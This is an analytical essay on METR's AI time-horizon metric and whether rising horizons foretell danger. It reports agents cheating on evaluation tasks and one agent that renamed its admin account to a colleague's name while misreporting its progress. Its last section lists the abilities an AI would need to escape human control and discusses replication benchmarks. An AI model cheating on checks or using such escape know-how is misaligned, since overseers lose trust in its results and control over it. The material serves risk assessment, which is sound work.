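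Time horizons have already had some of this political effect. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's chart helped start the campaign for slowing AI development, whose supporters include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has called the underlying test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

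The comparison between time horizons and carbon dioxide levels fails because they are different kinds of quantity. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air exists whether or not anyone measures it, and two good instruments will give the same reading. A time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on a particular set of tasks, the people who attempted them and the curve that researchers fit to the results. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by more than half, although the model was the same.

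The units are also less regular than those for carbon dioxide, where an extra part per million is the same amount of gas at any concentration. On METR's tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume that tasks longer than those in the current suite will follow the same relation between human time and difficulty. A straight line on METR's chart could therefore continue while the gains in ability behind it became larger or smaller.

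Steinhardt himself acknowledges another difference. Carbon dioxide was a natural thing to track because scientists understood how emissions cause warming, whereas the right measure for AI is "less obvious". Physics links the Keeling curve to the harm, but the link from time horizons to harm depends on steps 2 to 5 of the early-warning argument, each of which is open to dispute.

Another of Steinhardt's examples, testing for COVID-19, may be a closer match. The number of positive tests depended heavily on who was tested, so it was a poor estimate of how many people had the virus. It could still show that infections were doubling every few days, provided that testing practices stayed about the same. Time horizons can similarly show how fast AI abilities are growing, but they also depend on consistent testing, and METR has had to change its tasks as the models improved. Steinhardt treats deception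 and similar behaviour as a separate matter, for which good public measures don't yet exist.

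## How much does the trend depend on the choice of tasks and statistics?

The early-warning argument starts from the claim that rising time horizons reflect real growth in ability. That claim would fail if the trend came mainly from METR's choice of tasks or from the way METR turned the results into a single number. Several people have checked this by recalculating the horizons under other assumptions. They mostly reused METR's tasks and runs, so their checks can reveal statistical mistakes but not whether the tasks resemble real work.

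### A flexible curve in place of the straight line

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, published a detailed reanalysis in October 2026. They used METR's 228 tasks and its results for 26 models. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how hard tasks of each length are for AI:

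log-odds of success = α − β · f(log₂(human time))

Here α is the model's ability, and β is a number that is the same for all models. The function f is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which can become steeper or flatter but can't turn downwards. It is also the same for all models, so it converts human time into difficulty for AI.

If METR's assumption were exactly right, f would be a straight line. It is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so on average a task that takes a person 30 minutes is only slightly harder for an agent than one that takes 3 minutes.

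A model's 50% horizon is the human time at which α equals β · f. Where f is nearly flat, a small gain in ability moves the horizon a long way. As an invented example, suppose difficulty rises by 0.2 units per doubling of human time between 3 and 30 minutes, and by one unit per doubling between 30 minutes and five hours. Each range spans about 3.3 doublings, so moving the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes about 0.7 units of extra ability, while moving it from 30 minutes to five hours takes about 3.3.

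A second version of their model also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and repeated runs of one task to have similar results. The results are very similar. An agent gets the same result on every attempt at a task 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Running an agent six times on one task therefore yields much less information than running it once on each of six tasks.

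Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from those in the other four. Both of their versions were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the curves are nearly the same, so the correction hardly affects current horizons.

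They also plotted each model's ability score, α. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons do. METR's straight line gives wrong predictions of which tasks a mid-range model can do, but the horizons it produces track ability well. This supports the first step of the argument, because growth in α can be interpreted without human times. If α rises steadily, the odds of success on any given task grow by the same factor in each period. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example, the odds grow 1.8-fold each time the horizon doubles.

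Nguyen and Fithian, who don't dispute the exponential growth, also assume without testing that METR's tasks are representative and the human times are accurate.

### Errors in the human times

The human times are not very accurate. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable time from someone who had completed the task, so it used an expert's estimate. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) checked such estimates on tasks that people later completed under timed conditions, and found that 80% were within a factor of four of the true length. A single person's timed attempt is only a little more accurate, with 80% within a factor of about three. A contributor of one task complains in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that METR's data give 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 hours for the hard one.

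METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its average task times. If one person finishes a task in two hours and another gives up after six, METR records two hours, although the second attempt suggests that the task often takes longer. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, METR (2026) explains that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, but agrees that counting the failures would raise its estimates of task length. In the reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler counted the failures and got horizons 28–47% longer.

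ErnestScribbler mainly wanted to stop treating human completion times as exactly known. Including the uncertainty from failed attempts, small numbers of testers and expert guesses widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by only 14%, because errors on separate tasks partly cancel. A systematic error doesn't cancel, so it could produce the 2.3-fold change in horizons mentioned earlier, even though the doubling time changed by no more than 10%.

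The doubling time is stable because multiplying the time humans take on every task by the same factor multiplies every horizon by that factor too. On a logarithmic scale, this moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

An error that grows with task length does change the slope. Suppose METR's testers work at average speed on one-minute tasks but are twice as fast as the average professional on tasks that take them 1,000 minutes, because more skilled people take on the harder work. METR would count ten doublings between the two lengths, but an average professional's times would give eleven, so the true doubling time would be about 9% shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler says this is the only bias that could change the doubling time and has asked METR for the data to test it.

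Kwa and colleagues had a similar problem when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of repairs to real software. The horizon again grew exponentially, but it doubled faster. They attributed the faster doubling to time estimates that were too low for the easier repairs, which exaggerated the difference in length between easy and hard repairs.

The recent speed-up is less certain than the long-run growth, because errors in the estimated task lengths matter little over six years, with tasks from seconds to many hours, but can matter a lot over one year. METR credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that people have timed few of the longer tasks, so a consistent error in the estimates could distort the apparent speed-up of 2025. For example, a rise in task length from two hours to 16 in a year means a doubling every four months. If METR's figures are right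 for two-hour tasks but twice too high for 16-hour tasks, the true rise is from two hours to eight, or a doubling every six months.

### How far one model's horizon can move

Errors that hardly affect the trend can greatly change the result for a single model, especially one near the limit of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 is the best example, because METR had few long tasks to test it on and none above 30 hours. METR recalculated its 50% horizon in several ways:

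| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leave out public tasks and correct for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The 9-hour figure is odd because an agent that never failed a short task would be better than the real Opus 4.6, yet its horizon is shorter. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. When an agent fails a few of them, the software can only fit those failures by flattening the whole curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks and can add hours to the agent's horizon.

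The correction for errors in human times addresses the likelihood that METR's longest tasks are shorter than their ratings. When estimates are noisy, the largest ones are more likely to be too high than too low. To estimate the effect, METR added artificial errors to the human times, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to the case of no errors. The method is crude, and METR could not rule out a correction for the best models as small as zero or as large as 60%. In a simpler check, METR treated every task rated above eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered the horizons of recent models by 10–15%.

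About 15% of the tasks are public, including all five RE-Bench tasks in the suite. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by no more than 10%. Opus 4.6 is the exception because of four RE-Bench tasks, on which it succeeded in 86–100% of runs and its predecessor in 0–50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR thinks Opus 4.6 is simply good at optimisation problems like these. If so, the 12-hour figure is legitimate, but it still depends heavily on how many such problems the suite contains.

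The lowest figure in the table is 1.2 doublings below the highest, or about four months of growth at the November pace. It is at the bottom of Cotra's 5.3-to-66-hour interval. Most of METR's alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons, so the published figures for the best models are more likely too high than too low, at least if METR is right to leave out failed human attempts.

Estimates of the 80% horizon are less reliable. METR fits only two numbers per model, so it doesn't measure the 80% horizon separately, and it calls the figure "kind of an afterthought". METR's alternative curves up to double the estimate for recent models. Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), argues instead that it is about ten times too high, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. Since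 researchers disagree even about the direction of the error, published 80% horizons are weak evidence about operations that need high reliability. Moss thinks his correction would shift forecasts by no more than about a year, because it lowers the horizons of all the models together.

### Wrongly scored tasks

All these calculations assume that successes and failures were recorded correctly. In agent benchmarks generally, that record can be badly wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks. Seven had scoring that could misjudge whether the agent had succeeded, and seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant skill or fail despite having it. The resulting errors reached 100% of an agent's measured performance.

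Many of the errors inflate agents' scores. On τ-bench, where agents handle requests such as changing an airline ticket, an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the tasks and outscored one built on GPT-4o. Some of the requests were impossible, and the scoring counted doing nothing as correct. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write specialised code called kernels, overstated the share of correct answers by 31 percentage points. When Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they reduced overestimation by 33 percentage points.

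Other errors make agents look weaker than they are. Some graders marked correct answers as wrong because they weren't in the expected format, which lowered measured performance by 5.3% in one analysis that Zhu and colleagues cite. In WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, a limit on how often agents could load pages stopped them from finishing some tasks.

METR's suite uses none of these four benchmarks, and METR reviews its tasks and runs more closely than most. But its repairs for Time Horizon 1.1 show that its tasks had some of the same faults.

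Cheating is another source of error, apart from anything it might reveal about a model's motives. METR detected many cases in its review of GPT-5. Its reviewers correct the scores, so cheating makes a horizon too long only when they miss it. The correction can also make a horizon too short, because an agent that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

A simple calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Let c be the share of an agent's failures that undetected cheating turns into passes. At the point where the agent appears to succeed half the time, its true success rate is

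(0.5 − c) ÷ (1 − c)

If c is 10%, the true rate is 44% and, with a slope of 0.6, the apparent horizon is about 1.3 times the real one. If c is 25%, the true rate is 33% and, with the same slope, the apparent horizon is 2.2 times the real one.

Undetected cheating would shorten the measured doubling time if its rate were rising, but a constant rate would have no effect. If the rate, c, went from zero to 25% in a single year, a true doubling time of 131 days would look like 93 days. Nobody has published an estimate of c for METR's tasks, and a rise that steep seems unlikely given the reviews. But the example gives METR a strong reason to check long tasks with particular care, since there are so few of them.

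### Checks on the growth rate

The long-term trend combines two different sets of tasks, one-step questions for the earliest models and longer tasks for the rest, so it could be a product of combining them. To test this, Kwa and colleagues calculated the trend from 2023 to 2025 using only the longer tasks and extended it backwards. It agreed with the trend since 2019.

This is good evidence that growth was steady up to early 2025. The faster rate METR has reported since then would fail the same test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. Going back six years at one doubling every 131 days gives GPT-2 a horizon of about a thirtieth of a second, but METR measured two seconds. Either growth sped up, or something about the newer tasks makes it look faster.

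The choice of tasks explains some of the difference. The move to Time Horizon 1.1 shortened the doubling time for models since 2023 by about a fifth. That is more than twice as much as any of ErnestScribbler's variations did, and those changed the human times but not the tasks. METR also acknowledges that its selection of tasks may be biased, because it mostly writes tasks that current models can't do but that models might manage in a year or two. Long tasks that seem hopeless for AI are less likely to be included, which could make the newest models look better than they would on a fair sample of long tasks.

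Changing the curve while keeping the same tasks has much less effect. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* replaces METR's curve with one that can fall in steps of any size. For 18 leading models, it finds doubling times between 111 and 130 days, depending on the measure.

Defining the horizon differently, however, can greatly change the growth rate. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task length at which an agent is still more reliable than METR's human testers, who also fail more often as tasks get longer. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the usual one over the same period. It is the point where the agent's success rate falls below the humans', and when the two rates fall almost in parallel, a slight improvement in the agent moves that point a very long way. An agent that matched people at every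 length would have no finite horizon. The 1.9-month figure also depends on the failed human attempts, which METR distrusts. It is a poor basis for a forecast, but it shows that the doubling time depends on how the horizon is defined as well as on the agents.

### Past the longest tasks

The growth remains in all of these reanalyses. Models released in 2026 can do many METR-style tasks that models released in 2023 could not, and no plausible error in human times, curve fitting or scoring is large enough to explain a rise from minutes to many hours. That is enough for the first step of the early-warning argument. Estimates of any one model's horizon are much less certain, and could often be off by a factor of two or more in either direction, so it makes little sense to tie a policy to the exact day a model passes 24 or 40 hours.

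Forecasts of month-long and year-long horizons also assume that the relation between human time and difficulty stays the same beyond the longest tasks, an assumption Nguyen and Fithian question. The previous section's estimate of about nine months to reach a one-month horizon depends on it. If ability grew at the same pace but each further doubling of the horizon required only a fifth as much added ability, as on the flat stretch in the invented example, agents would reach a one-month horizon in about two months. If each doubling required twice as much, they would need about 19 months.

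Longer forecasts are even more sensitive. The AI Futures Project's model of AI timelines includes a number for how much harder or easier each successive doubling of the time horizon becomes. According to METR, changing that number alone could move the model's date for the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and there was little data to choose between the values. It is also unclear what a three-year horizon would mean, because METR's tasks at the time were all self-contained and none involved going back and forth with a person. An agent with that horizon might be able to run a project alone, or only with regular guidance from a manager.

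## Does success on short, checkable tasks carry over to long, open-ended work?

The second step of the early-warning argument is that agents' ability on short tasks carries over to work that takes months. Such work is rarely self-contained like METR's tasks. People change their minds about what they want, colleagues know things that nobody has written down, and a bad choice in the first week may cause no trouble until the tenth. Cotra's idea of dividing long projects into shorter ones deals with their length, but not with these other differences.

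### What a test leaves out

In the munge_data task, the agent has example files, so it can find out within seconds whether its script works. A person who chooses a new research direction may wait months to learn whether it was a good one. Real work also often has a vague goal. An employee asked to make a product "easier to use" must first decide what "easier" means, and may do careful work on the wrong problem.

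Long tasks are also harder when they involve other people or when mistakes can't be undone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent, which was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. None of the steps in the task was technically hard. Restarting the agent from an earlier point would have cleared its false belief, but the account would have kept its new name.

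### Messiness scores

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure such differences in their 2025 paper. They scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, each worth one point. A task earned a point, for example, if its environment changed while the agent worked, or if the agent could make an irreversible mistake, had to coordinate with others in real time, or had no way to check its own answer. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

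Among METR tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones, with success rates falling by about eight percentage points for each extra point on the messiness score. If that trend continued beyond the range of the data, a task with a score of 9 would have a success rate nearly 50 percentage points below that of a task of the same length and average messiness. METR had no tasks that messy, so it is unknown whether the trend continues.

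The researchers then found that agents improved at similar rates on the messier and less messy tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This is the best early evidence that messiness lowers agents' results without slowing their improvement. But even the messier tasks were self-contained and automatically scored, so they were only slightly messier than the others.

Agents may also disappoint at work because employers compare them with experienced staff, whereas METR uses newcomers' times. On repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors were much slower than staff. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the staff's times would predict. Measured against experienced staff, an agent will therefore have a much shorter horizon than METR reports, even on work that is no messier than the test.

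### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for agents' trouble with long tasks in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, with the minutes measured in human time. If k is the rate of such mistakes and S is the probability that the agent has made none so far, S falls at a rate proportional to itself:

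dS/dt = −kS

S(t) = exp(−kt)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is the half-life. To find the horizon for any success rate p, set S equal to p and solve for t:

t = −ln(p) ÷ k

The rate k cancels when one horizon is divided by another, so the ratios are the same for every agent:

80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon = ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5) = 0.223 ÷ 0.693 = 0.32

99% horizon ÷ 50% horizon = ln(0.99) ÷ ln(0.5) = 0.01005 ÷ 0.693 = 0.0145

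The table applies this to a 50% horizon of 27 hours, METR's November figure for the best public models. The last column uses METR's logistic curve with the slope of 0.6 from the earlier worked example.

| | Ord's model | Logistic curve, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% horizon | 8.7 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 90% horizon | 4.1 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 99% horizon | 23 minutes | 8 minutes |
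| Success on a one-month task (167 hours) | 1.4% | 17% |

On both curves, an agent that completes half of its 27-hour tasks succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person less than half an hour. The curves disagree more about long tasks. On Ord's model, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, so the agent is very unlikely to finish a month's work. On the logistic curve, its chance is about one in six, which might be good enough for someone willing to make many attempts.

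METR's published horizons don't fit Ord's model well. The model implies that the 50% horizon is 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of four to six. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. METR's evaluation put it at 25 minutes, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). For Claude Opus 4.6, the model predicts an 80% horizon of almost four hours, while METR's curve gives just over one. METR infers its 80% horizons from a fitted curve, so the gap partly reflects a difference between its assumptions and Ord's, but in both cases the model predicts more reliability on shorter tasks than METR's results suggest.

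The mismatch doesn't rule out a constant failure rate on any particular kind of task. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and mixing them flattens the overall curve. Suppose an agent's half-life is one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Its 50% horizon on the whole set is about three hours, and its 80% horizon is about 40 minutes. The ratio is 4.5, within the range that Kwa and colleagues found, even though Ord's model is exactly right for each kind of task.

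The timing of agents' mistakes is more direct evidence against a constant failure rate. If the rate were constant, an agent that succeeded half the time would make its fatal mistake 42% of the way through the median failed run. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the median was 18%. Agents often started with a bad plan or an invented fact and never recovered. The difference may be partly because failed runs continue long after the original mistake, which makes it look earlier. The systems were also teams of agents that mostly answered research questions, and an AI model, Claude, annotated the runs.

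The same study found that 72% of the failed runs contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Ord had noticed that people's success falls more slowly with task length than his model predicts, perhaps because they correct their mistakes. If agents learn to correct their mistakes more often, their success on long tasks could rise a great deal even if they make as many as before.

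### Developers who worked with AI

In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers on open-source projects they had worked on for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took around two hours each, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

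The result surprised many people because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour. But a task that takes somebody with five years' experience of a project two hours might take a newcomer most of a week, if METR's experience with its own contractors is typical. The trial also counted the time developers spent writing instructions, waiting and correcting the model's code. Benchmark scores, and therefore time horizons, don't include that time.

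METR repeated the trial with newer models and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero, but METR concluded in its progress report for that winter that recent models probably do speed developers up, and by more than the raw data suggest. Some developers refused to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study because they expected AI to help and didn't want to work without it, which removed the cases with the largest benefit. Many developers also ran several agents at once, so the time spent on a single task no longer had a clear meaning.

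METR now calls this kind of trial unreliable, but the direction of the change is still informative because the missing tasks would most likely have increased the speed-up. Within about a year, AI went from slowing experienced developers down to probably speeding them up on the same kind of work. However, even when supervising an agent saves time, the developer still supplies the goal and the judgment, so the trial can't show that the agent could manage alone.

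### Code that passes its tests

Automatic tests check whether a program works in the cases someone thought to test. A software project's maintainers ask for more, since they have to keep working with the code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026) compared the two standards. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written code changes and decided whether they would accept them.

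The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and, in some cases, failure to fix the original problem. METR allowed for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they approved only about two-thirds of the human-written changes that the projects had already accepted.

On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score. It also rose about ten points a year more slowly across successive models, though METR considered this second finding shaky. The agents had only one attempt and received no comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a rejected change. A round of feedback might remove much of the shortfall, but a competent person would have to provide it, and an agent working alone on an open-ended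 project would have to notice the faults itself.

### Tasks set by OpenAI's staff

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on the work that its own researchers hand to agents, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company estimated how often agents finished a task without anyone stepping in, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person:

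| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are far lower than you would expect from METR's horizons. Fitting a straight line to the log-odds of the two October figures gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found that its models did worse on employees' tasks than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite.

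Average success rates hide large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. OpenAI had announced in September that it had an automated "research intern" able to carry out tasks of a few days, but the announcement, an earlier report also called *Research acceleration* (2026), limits the claim to "well-defined research tasks under human direction". Udinmwen's results are consistent with that claim if few of the tasks that come up in a normal week are so well defined.

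The twelvefold gap might have little to do with messiness. If OpenAI's human times are those of researchers who know the project, they aren't directly comparable with METR's. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its staff on a handful of repairs to one organisation's software. Multiplying 2.2 hours by that ratio gives 11 to 40 hours, a range that includes 27. Familiarity with the project could therefore explain the whole gap, though so few repairs at one organisation can't settle the matter.

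Naam uses the same data to argue that benchmark forecasts are badly wrong. His chart for 80% success compares a horizon of 26.7 hours, extrapolated from benchmark scores for September, with an OpenAI figure of 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. But 26.7 hours is almost exactly METR's measured horizon at 50% success. At 80%, METR's curve would give closer to five hours. The extrapolation therefore accounts for about a factor of five in the 133-fold gap, rather than differences between METR's tests and OpenAI's work. The remaining gap of about 27-fold is still larger than the one at 50%, which suggests that agents are especially unreliable on real tasks that look easy. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks were impossible. Impossible tasks would lower the success rate at every length and shorten the 80% horizon most.

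### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November 2026 update added tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged the designs. In another, models rated the quality of philosophical arguments, and METR compared their performance with people's. The quality of an evaluation's design cannot be checked quickly. Designing one is also a good test of judgment, because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring and foresee how a model could pass without having the ability being tested.

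Newsroom America, summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at rating arguments. It also reports considerable improvement, with METR now grading the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Both reports may be true because a design could clear a minimum standard without being something METR would want to use.

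METR's own publications are more positive than the summary's headline that AI gains "lag on judgment". Kinniment and colleagues report that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, and that on coding and optimisation tasks they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. One of the five tasks in METR's (2026) September evaluation of Opus 5.5 was a collection of rated "conceptual arguments". This seems to be the philosophical task in the press reports, though the arguments may cover more than philosophy.

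METR limits its strongest claims to work with checkable answers. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) compared it with an earlier Anthropic model and judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". The main evidence was a contest, scored by time, to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

Two verbal grades a year apart show that models have improved, but they aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. Nobody knows how far "borderline" is from expert work, or whether the next step will be as easy as the last. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers made similar complaints about agents' research judgment, although they credited Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with helping to produce important insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

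### Long tasks that are easy to check

MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and the research group Epoch AI, helps to separate the length of a task from its open-endedness. An agent has to recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, an overview of METR's work, reports that preliminary results from spring 2026 indicate some models could already complete coding tasks of this kind that would take a person weeks. At the time, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about 12 hours.

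So length alone doesn't stop agents. When they recreate a program, the original's behaviour gives them an exact specification. They can compare outputs as often as they like and fix the differences one at a time, so a mistake does little damage if a comparison soon exposes it. This supports Cotra's argument that agents can complete very long projects in pieces, but only when each piece has a reliable check. Few people need an exact copy of an existing program, and a new program has no original to compare with.

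Time horizons in other domains test whether success carries over from one kind of task to another. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng of METR applied METR's method to benchmarks for science questions, mathematics contests, computer use, video and driving, though they often had to estimate how long the tasks take humans. In most of the domains, the horizon grew exponentially, doubling every two to six months, but its length varied widely between domains. For tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, though they grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's driving system grew much more slowly, taking well over a year to double.

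The study makes it unlikely that the trend is limited to METR's software tasks. It is much weaker evidence about open-ended work, because a mathematics contest has an answer key and a computer-use task has a correct final state. The slow progress in driving is also a reason not to assume that AI improves at the same rate in every domain. Driving is continuous, takes place among other people, and can involve irreversible mistakes. In those respects, it is more like the work that worries people than a mathematics contest is.

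### Is the gap closing or widening?

The gap between agents' horizons on tests and on real work can be measured as a difference or as a ratio. Suppose the horizon is one hour on tests and five minutes on real work, and both grow tenfold in a year. The test horizon is then 10 hours and the real-work horizon is 50 minutes. The difference has grown from 55 minutes to more than nine hours, but the test horizon is still 12 times as long as the real one. Since both horizons seem to grow exponentially, the ratio is the better measure.

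OpenAI's figures allow a rough check on that ratio. Between March and October, the odds that an agent would finish a task rose 2.9-fold for two-to-four-hour tasks and 3.6-fold for four-to-eight-hour tasks. At METR's pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would double 1.9 times in those seven months. With a slope of 0.6, this would raise the odds on a task of fixed length about 3.2-fold. Agents therefore improved on OpenAI's internal work about as fast as METR's trend implies.

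The agreement may be a coincidence. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over the period, and The Rundown AI points out that better choices about what to delegate could explain some of the improvement. If researchers instead gave agents harder work as their trust grew, the figures understate the progress. Still, a roughly constant ratio is the simplest interpretation, as it is for the messier half of METR's tasks and for computer use.

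Others think the gap is growing. Naam cites the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon, and Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), see a "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended tasks. The maintainers' reviews also suggest a growing gap. Neither Naam's result nor the reviews are strong evidence of a widening ratio, because Naam's result depends partly on forecasts that ran ahead of METR's measurements, and METR has doubts about its own figure for the maintainers. But both concern reliability or quality, which the 50% success rates in OpenAI's data barely measure. Agents could be keeping pace at finishing real tasks half the time while falling behind at finishing them well, and there is little evidence that the gap is closing.

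If the ratio is constant, the gap amounts to a delay. A twelvefold difference is 3.6 doublings, so at METR's recent pace, agents would perform as well on OpenAI's internal tasks in about 13 months as they do on METR's tasks today. Messiness would then keep agents out of real projects only briefly, which supports the second step of the early-warning argument for technical work that takes hours or days. For work that takes months and has no timely check, we have no measured ratio to extrapolate. Agents may learn it at the same pace with a longer delay, or they may need people to supply the judgment for much longer than the trend in checkable tasks implies.

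## Would skill at such tasks be enough to escape human control?

Even if agents learn to carry out technical work over weeks, the early-warning argument still depends on its third step, that such work includes what a system would need to do to escape human control. It clearly includes some of it, since installing a program on a server takes the same skill with or without permission. But keeping the program there while the server's owner hunts for it takes other skills, which an agent doesn't need when it converts data files or speeds up a program for METR, because no one is working against it.

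### What an escape would require

To keep running without permission, an agent would need at least five abilities. It would have to obtain computing power, and usually money to pay for it. It would have to copy itself by obtaining its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), moving them to another machine and starting the model there. It would have to stay unnoticed, even though its activity would leave traces in logs, bills and network traffic. It would have to anticipate its opponents, for example by working out what a security team would check next. Finally, it would have to withstand efforts to shut it down once people had found it.

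| Ability | What bounded tasks sample | What they mostly leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining computing power and money | Renting a server, passing an identity check | Earning money from strangers |
| Copying itself | Moving files, installing and starting a model | The protection around a real company's weights |
| Staying unnoticed | Short exercises in evasion | Weeks of activity that has to look innocent |
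| Anticipating opponents | Very little | People who investigate and change their tactics |
| Withstanding a shutdown effort | Keeping access to a machine | Staff who search for every copy |

The abilities an agent needs to escape human control depend on where it starts. An agent outside an AI company needs a copy of its own weights and a way to pay for machines. An agent already working inside the company could start more agents on the company's computers, using the model already running there. It would not need to steal weights or pay for machines, so it could start a rogue deployment even if it had failed every test of self-copying. A deployment inside the company is therefore easier to start, but it is probably harder to sustain because the company can switch off its own machines.

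### Testing the parts of replication

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, built RepliBench, a benchmark that measures the skills an AI agent would need to replicate itself. Its 20 evaluations cover obtaining model weights and computing power, replicating onto that computing power, and persisting there. Some tasks require the agent to buy computing power from a cloud provider or pass financial services' customer identity checks.

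AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models did best at the early stages, obtaining computing power and money, but struggled to copy themselves onto the machines and to keep their access.

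Suppose an agent must complete four independent stages to replicate. If it succeeds 60% of the time at each, its chance of replicating is 13%. If it succeeds 80% of the time at the two early stages and 40% at the two late ones, the average is still 60%, but the chance of replicating falls to 10%. Retries also help more at the early stages, because an agent that fails to rent one server can try another provider, while a clumsy attempt to keep access to a machine may alert its owner.

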